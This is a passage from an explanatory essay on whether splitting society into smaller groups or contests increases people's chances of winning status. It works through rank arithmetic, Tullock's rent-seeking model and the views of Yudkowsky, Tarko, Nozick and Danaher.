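Communities can also change whom people compare themselves with. In *Dunbar's Function* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human minds developed in small groups and cope badly with a world of billions. The title refers to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who used the brains and group sizes of 36 kinds of primate to estimate a natural human group size of 148. Yudkowsky does not take that number literally, but he thinks the general point is sound. Few people will meet Bill Gates or Angelina Jolie, but the media report on them so often that they seem a large part of the world. In a group the size of a hunter-gatherer band, more people could be the best at something that matters.

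Suppose a million people all play the same game. If they form 10,000 groups of 100 instead of a single ranking, the numbers change as follows, using the rank formula from the section on income:

| | One ranking of 1,000,000 | 10,000 groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First places | 1 | 10,000 |
| Places in a top ten | 10 | 100,000 |
| People above the median of their group | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Average rank, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

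Separation therefore lets far more people experience winning, but it cannot put more than half the members of any group above its median. The number of people in the top tenth also stays at 100,000. Separation helps only if people care about being first, or about being one of the ten best, rather than about the percentage of others they beat.

Who gets the extra first places depends on how the groups form. If they form at random, most of the extra winners are people who were already very good. A player who is better than 99 per cent of the million has a 37 per cent chance of being the best in a random group of 100 (0.99⁹⁹), while a player who is better than 90 per cent has a chance of only about 1 in 34,000 (0.9⁹⁹).

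Groups sorted by ability, like the divisions of a football league, spread victories much more widely. The player ranked 999,901st in the million comes first in the bottom group. But the 100th-best player now comes last in the top group, and may feel worse than before.

A group can also offer more activities. If 100 people take part in 100 unrelated activities with one winner each, some people will win several, and on average about 37 will win none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Some of those 37 could still think well of themselves by giving more weight to what they do best, but they would have to be content with less than first place.

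### Markets that split hierarchies

The economist Vlad Tarko argues in *Polycentric status contests* (2026) that markets tend to bring about this separation, so nobody may need to plan it. He accepts that contests for positional goods become more prominent as societies get richer, but he classifies these goods in a way that explains why competition for some does more harm than competition for others. He then uses a model of rent-seeking (spending resources to win a prize instead of to produce something) to examine how suppliers respond when the prices of positional goods change.

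Tarko concludes from the model that markets tend to break up the most harmful kinds of positional good into competing status hierarchies, that they make some positional goods disappear, and that they tend to turn the most damaging contests for status into more beneficial contests for prestige. Governments, by contrast, often protect a hierarchy's monopoly.

When everyone wants to join a club and the price of membership rises, other people have more reason to found a rival. The rival would be less attractive if the state filled its best posts only with members of the old club.

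Splitting a contest into smaller ones can reduce waste even though it leaves the average rank unchanged. In the economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of rent-seeking, each person's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. If *n* people compete for a prize worth *V*, each will spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². With 100 people and one prize of £100,000, each spends £990, for a total of £99,000. If they split into 50 pairs, each with a prize of £2,000, each person spends £500. The prizes are still worth £100,000 in total, but the contestants spend only £50,000.

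This answers part of the earlier objection that dividing society into many groups does not increase total status. People could be better off with the same amount of status if they wasted less on competing for it. But in this calculation people cannot leave their pair to compete for another prize, and fifty small prizes together are worth as much as the large one. Tarko's optimism similarly depends on whether people will accept a new hierarchy in place of the old one. Anyone can found a university, for example, but a new university cannot quickly offer Harvard's reputation.

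### Can people ignore everyone outside their group?

A small community protects its members from comparison only if they do not dwell on outsiders. Nozick's villager lost this protection when the basketball player Jerry West arrived, and people who go online can always see someone like West.

People can use information about other communities to find one that suits them, but they can also learn from it that others are doing better. A community could try to prevent this by keeping its members ignorant of other communities, but then they could not choose freely whether to leave. Nozick lists such ignorance among the problems his framework would face in the real world.

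But people can know about outsiders without comparing themselves with them. In the Finnish experiment, people's national rank mattered much less to them than their rank among similar people. Club chess players can watch a world championship and still enjoy beating a friend. Small groups may therefore work without being cut off from outsiders, provided their members care more about one another than about celebrities.

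People also sometimes choose a lower rank. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that having richer neighbours is less harmful than Yudkowsky suggests, because so many people move to richer countries. Another replied that some immigrants to Canada he knew had been quite despondent for a while because they had lost social position, even though they earned more. Both can be right, since someone may feel the loss of rank and still think the move worthwhile.

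### Some hierarchies count for more

The table counts all 10,000 first places equally, but Farrell's point about Scrabble and football applies here too, because winning in a famous group may bring more esteem and better jobs. Members of Nozick's communities will probably rank the communities as well as one another.

A society can reduce the material part of this difference more easily than the difference in esteem. In *The Problem of Self-Esteem*, Danaher argues that people are more likely to find their own niche in a society that no longer relies on work. If a dancer does not have to earn a living, it matters much less that employers pay accountants more. She might still envy a film star's fame, but she would have time to dance and people to dance with despite her low rank outside dancing.

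### Is a rank worth having if someone arranged it?

If first places are so valuable, a society could invent enough contests for everyone to win one. Yudkowsky's example is "playing tennis using a football", at which it would be easier to be the best than at Go. He finds this a little artificial and prefers natural specialities, meaning ones that would arise even without too many people competing to enter a field. Isaac Newton could specialise in physics, but today nobody can master all of it, so even the only physicist in the world would have to choose a part. If a physicist invents a tiny topic only to avoid rivals, coming first in it teaches others little about physics.

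For a similar reason, Nozick ruled out designing other people in his thought experiment to want above all to be one's slaves. Otherwise, people could imagine worlds full of such inhabitants, and those worlds would be stable.

Danaher's virtual worlds make the temptation more practical. A game could give each player 99 computer-controlled opponents programmed to lose. Everyone could then come first in a group of 100, and no person would come last. On a hedonist view, this could be good for players who enjoyed it. But a player who wants to beat other people would not get what they want, even if the game convinced them they had. And if the opponents lost however badly the player did, winning would not show skill.

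An arranged contest can still be worthwhile, however. In Go, a weaker player can start with several extra stones on the board, which makes the result uncertain. Both players know about the advantage, so the winner does not have to believe anything false about their ability. The weaker player still has to find good moves, and the stronger one has a reason to try.
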